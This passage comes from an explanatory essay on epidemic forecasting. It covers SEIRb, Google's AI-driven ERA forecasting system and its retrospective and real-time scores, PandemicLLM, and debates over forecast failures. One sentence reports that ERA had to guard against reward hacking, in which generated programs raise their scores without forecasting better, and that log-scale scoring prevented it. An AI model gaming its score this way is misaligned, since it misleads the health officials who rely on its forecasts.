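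SEIRb can leave out testing partly because of how it uses case data. The program adds up recent reported cases to estimate a reported infectious group, then uses that group to calculate how many new cases to expect. If testing misses a constant share of infections, that share cancels out, as it does in estimates of the growth rate. A sudden change in testing would disrupt this cancellation, but only while the change lasted.

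SEIRb's ranking calls for caution for two reasons. First, its designers made the forecasts after the fact, having studied which features worked, whereas the hub teams had to guess. Second, reacting to deaths should help most around turning points, but the comparison found no strong evidence that it did. All types of model did worse when the trend in deaths changed direction between the date of the forecast and the date it was for.

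A more recent experiment on another country's autumn 2020 wave supports the case for modelling behaviour. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) describes a system in which a language model estimates how much contact people will have each week, and an epidemic model uses those estimates to project the number of hospital patients. The system's four-week forecasts were more accurate than forecasts that held contact at its latest level, with the largest improvement towards the end of the four weeks. The behaviour predictions were least accurate when the government was about to change its policy and the language model had no information about the coming change.

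### Forecasting programs written by AI

Since 2025, software has increasingly chosen what forecasting models include. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). A language model writes a forecasting program, the system scores it on past data, and a tree search selects which programs to develop further. Dorfman and Brenner write in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* (2026) that the system considers thousands of options for a problem.

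The first COVID-19 test covered hospital admissions in the 2024–25 season. For each forecast, ERA chose a program by its performance over the previous six weeks. ERA's average score was 25.9, 11 percent better than the hub ensemble's 29.1. But the test was retrospective and used the final data, while the teams in the hub had used the figures available at the time, which hospitals later revised.

Bracher and Funk (2026) showed in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* that this accounts for almost all of the improvement. They grouped the forecasts by how much the latest figure was later revised. ERA and the ensemble scored equally well where the revision was 1 percent or less, but ERA's score was 31 percent better where it was more than 25 percent. The nine combinations of state and week with the largest revisions, out of 1,430, accounted for a fifth of the total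 difference. Forecasts dated 28 December 2024 accounted for 28 percent of it, because holiday figures are especially incomplete.

The mistake makes it possible to estimate how much reporting problems reduce a good forecaster's accuracy. ERA and the ensemble were equally accurate when the latest figures were right, so a perfect nowcast could have improved the ensemble's score by about 11 percent. The estimate is rough because weeks with large revisions may be unusual in other ways. It is also an average, and most of the gain would have come in a minority of weeks. Ma and colleagues, whose delay-correction experiment used a much weaker model, also found uneven gains, which were large in some places and almost zero in others.

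Google then entered the real competition in November 2025, submitting weekly forecasts of influenza admissions for every state, up to four weeks ahead. It soon added COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of lung infections in infants and older people. Because these forecasts were made in real time, they could not draw on later revisions to the data. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that they consistently matched or outperformed CDC's ensembles for all three diseases. According to Dorfman and Brenner, Google had the best average score of any team over the season for each disease.

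Reich, who runs the public leaderboards for influenza and COVID-19, is one of the paper's authors and was a consultant on the project, as Google Research (2026) disclosed. His involvement matters less than it might because the hubs received the forecasts before the outcomes were known. Bracher and Funk, who had no reason to favor the system, also describe its real-time performance as convincing. They add that Google had substantially changed the method, which now combined many programs instead of picking one. The success in 2025–26 therefore doesn't support the claim about 2024–25.

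Some of the programs were epidemiological theories translated into code, and a second AI system checked that each program followed its theory. Google also had to prevent reward hacking, in which a program improves its score without forecasting better. Martinson and colleagues found that scoring forecast errors on a logarithmic scale prevented it. A 20 percent error then counts about the same in California and Wyoming, whereas on an ordinary scale a small percentage error in California can outweigh a complete failure in Wyoming.

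A model can beat the ensemble over a season, though this is difficult. Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, lists the best influenza model in its *season summary 2025* with an average score of 128.6, 9 percent better than the ensemble's 140.8. ERA stood out by leading for three diseases at once, with little of the usual manual work. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) notes that the ensemble's accuracy declined that season when influenza admissions changed rapidly.

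The longer record of influenza forecasting gives little reason to expect one type of model to perform best. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that 6 of 23 models beat the baseline in 2021–22 and 12 of 18 did in 2022–23. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that statistical models were generally better than transmission models at forecasting doctor visits for flu-like illness, but neither type was consistently better at forecasting hospital admissions, the more recent target.

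PandemicLLM, which researchers at Johns Hopkins and Duke universities published in 2025, uses a language model to make forecasts directly rather than to write a forecasting program. BioTechniques' *AI tool for forecasting infectious disease risk* describes it as a framework for giving a language model several types of data at once, including recent case and hospital figures, state policies, and reports on new variants. The model then predicts whether hospital admissions will rise or fall over the next one to three weeks, and how sharply. Its main appeal is that it can use a written report about a variant before the variant has much effect on case and hospital figures. Its published tests used past COVID-19 data, so they need the same check as ERA's for later revisions to that data.

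### Why a good forecast may not answer a what-if question

A forecast that next week will resemble this week is often hard to improve on, but a governor can't use it to predict what would happen if schools closed, because nothing in it depends on whether schools are open. More sophisticated statistical models have a similar problem. Past data may show admissions falling after governments impose restrictions, but governments impose them when cases are high and people are already becoming cautious, so admissions could have fallen even if the restrictions did nothing.

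A model that includes transmission can project what happens when precautions change, but accurate forecasts don't show that this projection is right. For example, two models of the same city might both have an initial R of 3. In the first, 63 percent of people are immune and nobody is taking precautions, while in the second, nobody is immune and people have cut their contacts by 63 percent. R is about 1.1 in both, so their forecasts for the next few weeks will be almost identical and earn about the same score. If the city then drops its precautions, R stays at 1.1 in the first model and rises to 3 in the second.

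ERA can produce both transmission and statistical models, but it selects them by how well they forecast the next four weeks. That is the right test for a hospital deciding how many nurses it will need. A health department choosing between policies would need other evidence, such as antibody surveys, that its model correctly explains the current value of R.

Combined figures can hide errors in the same way. In August 2025 CDC expected the coming winter's peak in combined hospital admissions for COVID-19, influenza and RSV to be within 20 percent of the previous year's. The peak fell within that range, according to CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*, but the individual diseases didn't behave as the experts had expected. The combined forecast was good enough for planning hospital beds but would have been a poor basis for deciding which vaccine to promote.

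### Has epidemic forecasting failed?

Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner used the Georgia projection as one example in a much broader criticism of epidemic forecasting. They blamed forecasting failures on poor data, wrong assumptions, results that changed greatly with small changes in inputs, secrecy, groupthink and selective reporting. They also objected that governments had imposed severe restrictions based on such models while counting only one kind of harm.

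Many of these criticisms were fair in 2020. IHME's early curve was based on wrong assumptions and presented with far too much confidence, and a check against the calendar should have ruled out the Georgia figure. But a list of bad forecasts can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because it leaves out the forecasts that were roughly right. It also mixes forecasts with scenario projections, whose conditions may never have been met. The hub's records are better evidence. They show that death forecasts were useful a few weeks ahead, case forecasts were unreliable in surges, and most models were much less accurate beyond a month or two.

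In March 2020, Ioannidis calculated that about 10,000 Americans would die if 1 percent of the population caught the virus and 0.3 percent of those infected died. US deaths passed that number in early April. His calculation was an illustration based on those two assumptions, not a forecast, and many modellers defended their own figures in the same way.

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, two of whom had earlier criticised Report 9 for leaving out contact tracing, published a reply, *On single point forecasts for fat-tailed variables*. They argued that the size of a pandemic follows a fat-tailed distribution, in which rare events are so large that they dominate the average. They concluded that a single predicted number of deaths is nearly meaningless, and so is judging a forecaster by whether one number came true. They did not defend the forecasters' record. In their view, governments should act early,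 without waiting for an accurate forecast, because the worst outcomes are so bad.

That is a reasonable argument for acting early, in January or February 2020, when nobody knew how large the epidemic would be and a few weeks of precautions would have been a small burden by comparison. It helps much less with later decisions. A hospital in Austin deciding whether to cancel next week's operations can't prepare for the worst outcome every week, and neither can a state deciding when to reopen restaurants. They need forecasts with ranges that reflect the real uncertainty, and a public record of how often the outcomes fell within those ranges. Ioannidis and colleagues largely agreed. They recommended predicting distributions instead of single numbers and continually checking models against results, as the Forecast Hub had begun to do that spring.
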